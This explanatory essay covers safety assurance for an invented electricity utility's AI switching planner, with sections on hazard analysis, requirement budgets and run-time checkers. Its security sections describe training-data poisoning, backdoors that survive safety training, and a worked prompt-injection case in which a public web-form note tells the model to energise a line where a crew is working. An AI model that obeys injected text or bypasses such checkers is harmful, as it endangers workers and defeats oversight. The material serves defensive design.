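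The software enforced the geographic limit itself. It would not start the self-driving system away from a mapped route, and it sounded an alert when the car was about to leave the mapped area. If the operator did not take over, it sounded another alert and gradually slowed the car. Uber relied on the operator to notice when other conditions, such as the weather, were outside the limits. A written limit is of little use unless a person or the system can detect when it has been crossed and the designers have decided what happens next.

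The utility might begin with the conditions below. Like everything else about the company, the figures are invented.

| Condition | Limit | How the company learns that the limit no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | At least 80% of sensors in the damaged area have reported in the last five minutes | Software counts them |
| Switch positions | Every switch in the plan is in the position shown on the network map | Software compares the map with signals from the switches |
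| Crews at work | No more than 30 | Software counts the entries in the crew record |
| Damage | No more than 25 separate faults | Software counts them, but only after someone has reported them |
| Flooding | No water in any substation that the plan uses | Someone has to see it and call |

Software can only partly enforce the last two limits, so written procedures need to require control-room staff to ask about them. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs can help with conditions that nobody listed, but it cannot detect a flooded substation that has no sensor.

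The company also has to decide what to do if conditions change in the middle of a plan. Stopping halfway may leave a hospital without supply, while carrying on may mean basing switching decisions on readings that are no longer correct. A warning at 25 crews, before the limit of 30, would give staff time to finish or undo the current step.

A list of permitted conditions is still incomplete without an estimate of how often each one occurs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the reason in a formula:

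P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. Suppose that 1% of storm drafts and 0.1% of calm-day drafts are dangerous. If one draft in ten is a storm draft, 0.19% of all drafts are dangerous. In a bad winter, when three in ten are storm drafts, the rate almost doubles to 0.37%, even though the model has not changed.

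### From losses to unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find hazards and their causes without a record of past failures. It assumes that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because components can interact dangerously. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure, which starts with losses. A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders cannot accept. The utility might name three: someone is killed or injured (L-1), equipment is damaged beyond repair (L-2), and customers go without power long enough to come to harm (L-3).

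The team then lists the hazards that can lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe a state of the whole system that its designers can control and want to prevent. It should not name a broken part, which is a cause, or use the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten. The utility needs only four at first:

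- **H-1:** A line is live while a crew is working on it (L-1).
- **H-2:** A line is live while it lies within reach of the public (L-1).
- **H-3:** Equipment carries more current than its rating allows (L-1, L-2).
- **H-4:** A hospital is without supply for longer than its backup power lasts (L-1, L-3).

The company can now define a "dangerous" plan, in its limit of 1 in 4,000, as one that would bring about any of these states if carried out. A plan that never arrives can also lead to H-4, but the limit covers only plans that the company carries out, so missing plans need a separate limit. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "no line may be live while a crew is working on it".

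Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In table form, the utility's would start like this:

| Controller | Actions | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room staff | Request or stop a plan, send crews to lines | Sensor readings, the draft plan, radio calls from crews |
| Planner (the AI model) | Draft an order of switch operations | Sensor readings, network map, field reports, crew record |
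| Checker | Pass or reject a draft | The draft, network map, crew record |
| Repair crews | Start and finish work on a line | Radio instructions, their own tests of the line |

One weakness is that crews' radio reports to the control room reach the planner and the checker only if somebody copies them into the crew record.

For each action, the team then asks when it could lead to a hazard. An action can be dangerous in four ways:

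| Way of being dangerous | Example from the utility |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The planner drafts no plan while a hospital is on its last hour of backup power (H-4) |
| It occurs in the wrong context | The planner drafts a plan that closes a switch feeding a line while a crew is working there (H-1) |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The plan closes a switch before opening the one that isolates a fallen line (H-2) |
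| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The plan keeps a temporary route through a small transformer in use after demand has risen (H-3) |

Leveson and Thomas call such an entry an unsafe control action. It must describe the actual situation, such as "while a crew is working there", rather than the controller's information about it. The phrase "when the crew record wrongly lists the line as clear" describes a cause, which belongs in the next step. They also tell teams to keep an action on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, crews may connect a line to earth before touching it, which should cut the supply if someone switches the line on, but no one would deliberately design a planner to rely on that.

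According to the handbook, the four categories are provably complete, but the analyst still has to supply the contexts. The method would have made an engineer at Uber ask when a failure to brake could be dangerous. She would still have had to think of a person away from a crosswalk, though the operators could have given her that answer.

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how each dangerous action could happen. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Thomas (2024) traces the loss backwards. The computer switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air, 40 metres up according to the handbook, because its software had registered a landing. The legs had vibrated as they unfolded and set off the touchdown sensors. This is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven because nobody recovered the lander. Engineers had expected false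 signals from the legs, but the software requirements did not mention them.

### Working one unsafe action down to requirements

The action to prevent in the utility's case is a draft that closes a switch feeding a line while a crew is working there. The team might find these scenarios:

- A crew has moved to the next pole without updating the crew record.
- Someone fitted a temporary connection in an earlier storm, so a line that looks isolated on the network map is still connected.
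- The draft is sound when the planner produces it, but a crew starts work on the line before the switch closes.
- The records are correct, but the planner still routes power through an occupied line, because few of its training examples had so many crews at work.
- An outsider has altered a field report, a possibility that needs a separate analysis of attacks.

Better training could prevent only the scenario in which the records are correct and the planner still makes a mistake, so the requirement on the model should cover only that scenario: "When the crew record and network map are correct, the share of drafts that close a switch feeding an occupied line stays below a fixed limit." The company can test this by replaying storms with known crew positions. It still has to derive the limit from the target for the whole system.

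The requirement on the rest of the system covers the unreported move and the crew that starts late: "No crew starts work on a line until the crew record lists the line as occupied. Only that crew can clear the entry, and the checker reads the record again immediately before each switch closes." Under this rule, a forgotten update usually leaves an empty line marked as occupied, which delays supply but puts nobody in danger. A tired crew can still break the rule, so the company would want to count how often that happens in drills. The temporary connection needs another requirement, perhaps that nobody may fit one without changing the map.

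### Comparison with failure-mode analysis

Engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for this kind of work. They list the components, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure, often with a probability. This works well for a switch that sticks or a radio with a flat battery, because engineers know how such parts fail and how often, but nobody can complete the list for a learned planner on a new task.

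Even a good list of hazards can miss interactions. Before the two Boeing 787 battery failures of January 2013, the batteries' maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. According to Leveson and Thomas, the designers relied on valves to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves' control system. In the Tempe crash, the car's computer recorded no sensor or system failure.

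Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Leveson devised STPA, and their handbook refers readers to its users' workshops for details, so an outsider should be cautious about the claim that this was true in every comparison. The utility would do well to use FMEA for its switches and radios and STPA for the system as a whole. Because STPA considers worst cases and gives no probabilities, the utility still needs another way to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 4,000.

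Several groups have adapted STPA for AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that analysts who study training data or a model in isolation miss hazards that arise between components or from the way a company develops them. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University has promoted the method for several years. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, presented it for software that contains language models, and SEI (2026) recommended it in an April 2026 webcast for building assurance about safety and security. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. It cites a prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, but argues that STPA scenarios would still improve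 their risk assessments.

### Why "robust" depends on the task

The same error can matter in one use of a model and hardly at all in another. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022), also from the SEI, gives the example of a detector that finds vehicles in aerial images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the main concern because they can overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, the user has more time to check each alarm, and missing a vehicle is worse than raising a false alarm. A change in lighting that causes extra false alarms would therefore be a serious weakness in reconnaissance but only a minor one in surveillance.

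Researchers who try to prove that neural networks are robust have mostly used a definition that makes no reference to the task. A model f has pointwise robustness at an input x if its output stays the same for every input y within a distance η of x:

f(y) = f(x) for every y with d(x, y) ≤ η

Here d is a formula for the distance between two inputs. For pictures, it might be the largest change to any single pixel.

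Bloomfield and colleagues concluded in 2019 that proofs of this kind give little confidence, for several reasons. Nobody has a principled way to choose η, so researchers pick values that are arbitrary and conservative. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and engineers cannot list every future input at which the model should be stable. The usual distance formulas also match human perception poorly. If a camera moves slightly, nearly every pixel near an edge may change although the scene looks the same to a person. Attackers also don't need to limit themselves to changes too small to see, since they can cover a stop sign.

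They are right about cameras, but the objection to η is weaker when the distance comes from a measuring instrument's known error. Suppose the utility's meters have an error of at most 2%, and a model approves a switching step if the load is below 400 amperes. At a reading of 390, the true load is at most 397.8, so the approval stands and the model is robust at that point. At 395, the true load could be 402.9, which would change the answer. More training would not help, because the reading is too uncertain. The utility can have the model refuse every step when the reading is above 392 amperes. Small errors near 392 will still change the model's answer, but they now lead only to an unnecessary refusal.

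Pointwise robustness measures how sensitive a model is to numerical noise around a known input. This is useful for comparing two versions of a model, or for checking an input whose noise has a known physical limit. However, a model that gives more than one answer cannot be robust at every point, because its answer has to change somewhere. Pointwise robustness also does not imply correctness, since a model that approves every step is perfectly stable.

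For most inputs, the utility would do better to start from the things that actually change during a storm. For each one, it sets a range and asks which hazard could follow:

| Variation and cause | Range | Possible hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter error | Up to 2% of the reading | H-3 | No plan exceeds a rating, even with the largest error |
| Sensors without power | Up to 20% in the damaged area | H-1, H-2 | No plan treats a line as dead because its sensor is silent |
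| Hurried or misspelled field reports | As found in past storms | H-1 | The planner treats every line that a report might mean as occupied |
| Field reports in a different order | Any order | None, if the plan is still sound | None, as long as the plan is sound |

The two approaches differ when reports are reordered. If the planner then produces a different but equally sound plan, it fails a pointwise test even though nobody is in danger. The 20% figure for silent sensors comes from the operating conditions, which require readings from at least 80% of sensors. Whenever the company widens those conditions, it therefore has to test the model over a wider range.

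### From a system target to a model metric

Pai shows how to turn a target for a whole system into a requirement on the model. The example is a system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs and alerts pilots if their aircraft approaches one while taxiing. Pilots already watch for these signs, so a failure of the alert counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows such a failure once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis divided that allowance among the components, so the sign detector and the logic that confirms a sighting may together miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 approaches.

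The detector has time to examine 12 pictures on each approach. The system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one picture, and the pictures are independent, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. The formula gives 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down to 0.1 for a margin, which brings the chance of failure to about 5 in 100,000. The requirement on the model is therefore that it finds the sign in at least 90% of test pictures that contain one. A model that misses one picture in ten can be good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 approaches.

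The earlier analysis had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only 5 detections. Under Pai's formula, that combination fails about 4 times in 10,000, twice the target.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Misses tend to come in runs, as with the stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues. If low sun made the detector miss all 12 pictures on 1% of approaches, and it missed 9% of pictures at random on the others, its overall miss rate would be just under 10%, which meets the requirement. Yet the system would fail on at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the target. Pai acknowledges that real pictures are not independent and says that engineers may use the assumption to set requirements but not to verify them. He also keeps a separate requirement on whole approaches, which is more trustworthy than the per-picture one. His method does not yet cover false alarms,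 and it assumes that no other object nearby looks like the sign.

Pai would include robustness in the same budget. Aviation engineers treat ordinary software's failures on unusual inputs as a sign of inadequate requirements, and he argues that a model's fragility is likewise a sign of poorly defined operating conditions. He proposes dividing the permitted error rate between abnormal inputs and ordinary unseen ones. He has not yet worked out how to measure the two separately, but the idea fits the utility's purpose, since a crew is in the same danger whichever kind of error put power on the line.

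The utility can now find its missing number. A wrong crew record can mislead both the planner and the checker, so the company might reserve half of its limit, 1 in 8,000 plans, for dangerous plans that result from wrong records. At 400 plans a year, that is one every 20 years. The other half is for mistakes that the planner makes with correct records. If the checker misses at most one dangerous draft in 80, as in the earlier illustration, the planner may produce at most one in 100, because 1/100 × 1/80 = 1/8,000. (The even split is also only an illustration.)

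An average of one in 100 is still too loose. Suppose the company drafts 40 of its 400 plans in severe storms. Four of those 40, or one in ten, could be dangerous, and the company would still meet the average if the other 360 were harmless. The calculation also assumes that the checker does as well in storms as on calm days, which nobody has shown. The company should apply the limit of one in 100 to storm drafts separately.

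## Preparing for attacks that have no catalogue

When the utility's team worked out how a draft could put power on a line where a crew is working, it set aside the possibility that an outsider may have altered a field report. Claim 5 in the tree is that an altered report can't lead to a dangerous plan, and the company has no evidence for it yet. Records of past storms won't provide any, because an attacker can wait for the night when the most crews are out.

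In the example, nobody has written a list of known attacks on a model that drafts switching plans. But the team knows its own system, so it can find out who can put data into the model and what actions the model's output can trigger, and plan its defences around that.

### Where an attacker can interfere

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the main kinds of attack. In the most direct kind, someone manipulates an input while the model is in use. Image classifiers have mistaken altered stop signs for speed-limit signs, and a false meter reading could mislead the utility's planner.

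An attacker can also poison the training data by adding or altering examples. The model may then perform worse at everything, or it may behave normally until a particular pattern appears in an input, so ordinary tests miss the problem. Developers of large models are exposed to this attack because they collect data from many websites. A published training set may be only a list of web addresses, and anyone who controls one of those sites can change its content. To guard against this, publishers can issue a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. Anyone who downloads the data can then recompute the hash and check that it matches.

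Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it processes through the same channel. The attacker only needs to place text where the model will read it, and doesn't need access to the system itself.

Finally, someone may have tampered with a model or another component before the customer received it. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviour in a supplied model survived the customer's further training, and others in which it survived safety training. A customer can often audit open-source code for such tampering but may be unable to find it in a model's weights. Researchers have also produced language models that look harmless until the customer compresses them to run on a smaller computer, so the customer should test the exact file it will run.

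### What the catalogues cover

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. The goals are to stop the system from working, make it give wrong results, extract private information and, for generative models, get around restrictions on their use. For generative models, the taxonomy lists four things an attacker might control or access: the training data, the model itself, user queries, and resources such as documents and web pages that the model reads in use. A team with a new task can use this list straight away because it does not depend on any particular attack technique.

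Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy, and ordinary attacks on the computers that run the model, which other taxonomies cover. They also give no advice on how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on how the system is used. They counted more than 11,000 research papers published on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 and do not claim to cover them all.

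MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' aims ("tactics") and methods ("techniques"), along with countermeasures and case studies. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Each technique in that version also has an evidence grade, such as "feasible", which means that it has worked in a research or academic setting.

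ATLAS is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one joint project with companies helped to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now releases updates every month and has begun to publish rapid reports after major incidents. ATLAS probably still has a good deal missing, because it needs additions every month, though Cunningham and Dotter, who work on the project, call it "definitive".

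Both catalogues help a team avoid forgetting whole classes of attack. The software consultancy Thoughtworks observes in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick. However, neither catalogue shows what an attack would do to the utility's network. An attack that makes a model unavailable for six hours is a nuisance in an office, but at the utility it could leave a hospital without electricity after its backup power runs out (hazard H-4).

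### Starting from what an outsider can reach

The team can analyse attacks on a new task in four steps:

1. List every input to the model and everyone who can write to it. Include suppliers, contractors, members of the public and the model's own earlier outputs if it reads them again.
2. Assume that the input will fool the model, or that the model will obey any instruction in it.
3. Trace the worst action that could follow, through the rest of the system to one of the hazards.
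4. Change the design until that action is impossible or harmless.

One way to make the change is to remove authority, so that the model cannot take the action at all. Another is to separate commands from data, so that outside text never reaches the part of the system that decides what to do. The team can also authenticate the source, for example with a digital signature that shows which meter sent a reading, or add an independent source that the same attacker could not also alter. Removing authority is usually the best option because it works whatever the input contains. Authentication is weaker because a message from a verified sender can still be false, as when a crew leader with a valid login reports the wrong line.

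The procedure requires an assumption about what an attacker can reach, but not about which trick he uses. The company can list the people with access to its crew record because it grants that access, but it cannot list every input that might mislead a model, and the next discovery could make such a list obsolete. Before prompt injection was named in 2022, a team could have noted that anyone can write to a mailbox, assumed that a message could mislead the model, and refused to let the model forward messages on its own.

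For the invented utility, the analysis might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | Worst result if it misleads the model | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field reports | Crews, contractors, and the public through a web form | A draft that energises a line under repair (H-1) | Separate commands from data |
| Crew record | Control-room staff, crews, and anyone who can pass for a crew on the radio | The same, and the checker approves it | Authenticate each crew before clearing its entry |
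| Sensor readings | The meters' maker, and anyone who can reach the meters or their data link | A draft that overloads a transformer (H-3) | Sign the readings and compare them with neighbouring meters |
| Network map | Engineers and the supplier of the map software | A draft that makes a fallen line live (H-2) | Require a second engineer to approve every change |
| Training examples | Anyone with access to the archive of old plans | Dangerous drafts in a situation that the attacker chose | Keep a protected copy of the archive and log every change |
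| Model file | The supplier, and anyone who can replace the file | Any draft at all | Let the model propose plans but never operate a switch |

The crew record is the most dangerous input because the planner and the checker both use it. The rule that only a crew can clear its own entry already deals with forgotten updates. To guard against an impostor, the control room also has to confirm that the voice on the radio belongs to the crew.

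PAS 11281 covers the link between security and safety for connected vehicles. For AI in general, Vassilev and colleagues describe the relation between attacks and safety as an area of ongoing work. The utility can make the connection itself by ending every row of its table with one of the hazards it has already defined. It then needs no separate scale for security risks, and it can see when existing measures already prevent the hazard an attack would cause.

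The method does not estimate how likely an attack is, and it treats a contractor who has worked for the company for twenty years as a hostile stranger until someone decides otherwise. It also fails if the team overlooks an input, such as a remote connection that a supplier uses for maintenance. To find missing inputs, the team can check which row of the table each technique in the ATLAS catalogue would come under. If a technique fits no row, either it does not apply or the team has missed an input.

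### How much filters help

Many companies sell or publish filters meant to detect and block malicious inputs, but attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting to them. Vassilev and colleagues say researchers should try hard to break their own defences before publishing them, but this is difficult and slow. In their account, that is partly why new defences often look powerful and then fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

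In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a command to the database. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

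David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and effect of attacks, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop them. He thinks an attacker who can influence the model's input may be able to use every tool the model controls, so developers should use ordinary, predictable software to limit what those tools can do. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A member of the public may report a fallen tree to the utility but may not order a switching operation, so a model that reads the public's reports should not be able to order one either. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

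Filters can still make an attack harder, and marking outside text as data makes a model less likely to follow instructions in it. Logs help too, because an attacker usually has to refine his method, and a series of failed attempts may reveal the attacker. But the utility should not rely on a filter to support claim 5. A test might show that the filter blocks 99% of a set of known attacks, but an attacker would look for one that it doesn't block.

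### Designs that restrict the flow of data

A more promising approach accepts that the model may follow hostile instructions and limits what can come of it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once a language model has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They describe six designs that apply this principle, each with a different cost:

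| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into an item from a fixed menu and never sees the result | Cause a wrong choice from the menu, if he can influence the request | Engineers must foresee every useful action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an e-mail | The model cannot revise its plan after reading the data |
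| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misjudged | The task must divide into independent pieces |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns | The planning model works with material that it cannot see |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside data | Change the data that passes through the program | The program must provide for every case in advance |
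| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion | The answer cannot take account of what the system deleted |

Suppose a user asks an assistant designed this way to send today's schedule to her boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to two actions, reading the calendar and sending an e-mail to the boss's address. Instructions that a stranger has put in a calendar entry cannot add a third action or another recipient, but they can still change what the e-mail says.

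Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed CaMeL in 2025. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it as an example of the code-then-execute design. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone. The program can pass outside text to a second model that has no tools, then use the answer without showing it to the first model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss what these designs give up in ten case studies, but do not measure success rates. Their e-mail assistant would lose little, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger has written. A programming assistant would lose much more if it could see only a formal list of a library's functions, without explanations or examples. An assistant that answers questions from a database could no longer look at its first results and decide whether they are sufficient. The loss from separation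 is unlikely to be the same for every task, so the utility has to estimate its own.

### A field note from an outsider

Suppose that during a storm someone uses the utility's public web form to report a fallen tree on line 22. In the same note, the sender tells the model that the crew on line 14 has left and that the line should be switched on. In fact, the crew is still working there.

In the simplest design, one language model reads every note, the crew record and the network map, then drafts the plan. If it follows the passage, it drafts a plan that makes line 14 live. The checker compares the draft with the crew record, finds the crew on line 14 and rejects the plan. The crew is safe only because the record is right. If the company had also let the model update the crew record from field notes, to save its staff typing, the model would have removed the crew from the record and the checker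 would have approved the plan.

The first important design choice is therefore to ban any route from field notes to the crew record. The ban has few drawbacks, and ordinary access rules can enforce it without any judgement about a note's contents.

Next, the company can keep the wording of notes away from the planner. A separate model reads one note at a time, with no tools and no access to the crew record or any other note. It fills in a form with three fields: the line, the kind of damage and the urgency. Each field accepts only values from the company's own lists, and conventional software discards anything else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar form for a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, and conclude that it rules out prompt injection in the summary. The form has no field that could hold the passage about line 14. At worst, the reading model enters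 damage on a line that has none.

The fixed form also makes it possible to test every false note an attacker could submit. If the invented company has 600 lines, 8 kinds of damage and 4 levels of urgency, the form can have only 600 × 8 × 4 = 19,200 different contents. The company could add each of these in turn to a replayed storm and inspect every resulting draft, which would be impossible with free text. Exhaustive testing is only practical for single false notes, however, because there are about 184 million pairs of different entries.

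A form keeps outsiders from giving the planner instructions, but they can still submit false information. The company therefore adds a rule that an outside note may add restrictions on the planner but not remove them. A note can mark a line as damaged, which tells the planner not to use it, but only a crew or a control-room engineer can mark it as repaired. A false note then makes the planner more cautious about one line, but it also sends current through others. By reporting false damage on several lines, an outsider could steer the planner towards a line of his choice. If he has watched a crew move to that line without updating the record, he could endanger them. The rule that no crew starts work before the record lists its line as occupied protects them, so security here depends on a procedure that the team wrote to prevent accidents.

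False reports can also cause delay. The approved conditions allow no more than 25 separate faults, so an outsider who invents 26 could take the whole system outside those conditions on the worst night of the year. The company could keep a separate count of faults reported only by the public until a crew, a sensor or a telephone call confirms them. It should not ignore unconfirmed reports, because some will be true and a fallen line may be lying in a garden. Control-room staff would first check reports of faults that affect supply to a hospital.

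Claim 5 was too broad for any test to support. The team can now replace it with narrower claims:

| No. | Claim | Evidence the company can collect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | No field note can change the crew record | A review and tests of the access rules | Ordinary software practice can support it |
| 5.2 | The planner receives only listed values from outside notes | Tests of the code that checks the form | Ordinary software practice can support it |
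| 5.3 | When the crew record is correct, false damage entries do not lead to a dangerous plan being carried out | Replayed storms with one or more false entries | Unsupported |
| 5.4 | An outsider cannot clear a crew's entry | Drills in which someone imitates a crew on the radio | Unsupported |

None of these claims requires the reading model to recognise an attack. Claims 5.1 and 5.2 would still hold if the company replaced that model with a better or worse one.

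### Whether separation defeats the purpose

An engineer at the utility might object that the company wanted a language model because storm reports don't fit on a form. A lineman may write that a pole is leaning towards a school and will probably fall before morning. Reducing this to "line 31, damaged pole, urgent" loses the details a good planner would use, and a web form with three menus could collect the rest without a model.

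Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede much of this for general-purpose assistants, which they think are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose building assistants for particular applications, where designers know which actions the task requires and can forbid the rest. This approach suits the utility, but some of the six designs do not. For example, fixing the switching plan before reading any reports would be useless, because the right plan depends on the damage.

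The model also keeps most of its value. It still turns hundreds of misspelled messages into usable entries within minutes, work that frightened customers and exhausted crews would have to do themselves with a web form. The planner still drafts a plan from those entries. To get remarks like the lineman's about the school to a person, the reading model could have one more yes-or-no field, "contains something that does not fit", and staff would read the flagged notes in full. An attacker could set this field to "no" in his own note, but that would only hide his text from the staff.

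Control-room staff's approval of each plan is worth having in addition to separation, but it is a poor substitute for removing the free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. During a storm at three in the morning, many staff would be tired, and they would face the most drafts with the least time to read them.

Before it builds anything, the company can measure how much important information the form would lose. Its engineers could take 200 notes from past storms and count those with details that matter to the switching plan but don't fit the form. If they find 6, or 3%, staff can read such notes themselves. If they find 80, the form needs more fields, and the engineers should repeat the test with a better form and new notes. If the number stays high, no safe form can hold the notes that matter most, and the company should have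 people read the field reports and use the model only for drafting.

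## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

A fixed form stops outsiders from giving the utility's planner instructions, but the planner can still draft a dangerous plan by mistake. Claim 3 in the tree sets a limit on how often that happens, and claim 4 requires the checker to stop enough of those drafts. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. An unproven component proposes an action, a simpler component checks it against fixed limits while the system is in use, and a fallback takes over if the action would break a limit.

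The unproven component can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio without effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its software does not model why a pilot dives, so it would have done the same for a faulty autopilot.

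### From draft to switch

In the invented utility, run-time assurance works like this:

1. The planner sends a draft to the checker. It has no connection to the switches.
2. The checker reads the crew record, the switch positions and the equipment ratings, and works out the state of the network after each step of the draft.
3. It compares each state with ten fixed limits, such as "no line is live while the crew record lists a crew on it".
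4. If every state is within the limits, the draft goes to control-room staff, who can stop it. The checker reads the crew record again immediately before each switch closes.
5. If any state breaks a limit, the checker rejects the draft, and staff write a plan by hand as the fallback.

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control from the learned controller to a verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this is meant to restrict the learned controller's authority, and that the learned controller remains unverified. The restriction only works if the learned controller can reach the equipment only through the decision module, a condition that Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call the no-bypass rule in *Generator-Independent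 Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. A maintenance login that lets the learned controller operate one switch directly would break this rule.

### What the checker needs

The checker needs accurate information about the present state, and Wan and colleagues prove that no amount of clever programming can replace it. Take two situations that call for opposite decisions, such as a crew that has left line 14 and a crew that is still there. Let α be the chance that the checker passes a dangerous plan in one situation, and β the chance that it withholds a sound plan in the other. Let δ measure, from 0 to 1, how well the available information separates the two. Then

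α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the crew record is the same whether the crew has left or is still there, and the checker has no other source of information, δ is 0. A checker that passes 95% of plans when the crew has left must then pass at least 95% when the crew is still there. A tracker in the crew's vehicle would help by raising δ.

The checker also has to act while the fallback can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. If the brakes can slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, and the wall is *d* metres away, the speed *v* is safe only when

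v² ≤ 2ad

With *a* = 5 and *d* = 40, the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second. At 25 metres per second, the car would need 62.5 metres to stop. The checker has to base its speed limit on how hard the car can brake, because a checker that tested only whether the car had touched the wall would approve every speed until the crash. It also has to allow extra distance for the time it takes to react.

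For a switching plan, acting early means checking the whole plan before the first step. At the utility, four steps could each respect every limit but together leave a line under repair as the only route to a hospital. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar check for vehicles, which tests whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its later checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

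The checker has to be simple enough for engineers to verify. A planner that must order 12 switch operations chooses among 479,001,600 possible orders, while the checker follows only the one in the draft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers verifying a safety mechanism can ignore the main controller's performance goals and need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This is a large advantage when the controller is a model, because retraining it would otherwise put all the earlier evidence in doubt. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, since the checker will miss some errors.

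A checker offers less advantage when checking is as hard as the task. A checker for a pedestrian detector, for example, would also have to find the pedestrian. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests comparing different kinds of sensor in such cases, such as the distance measured by a laser scanner with that from a pair of cameras. The comparison can reveal that one sensor is wrong, though not always which one.

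### An AI pilot inside an old safety envelope

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used run-time assurance to let AI agents fly a fighter jet. Its X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the school had already used for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but left the core of the safety trips unchanged.

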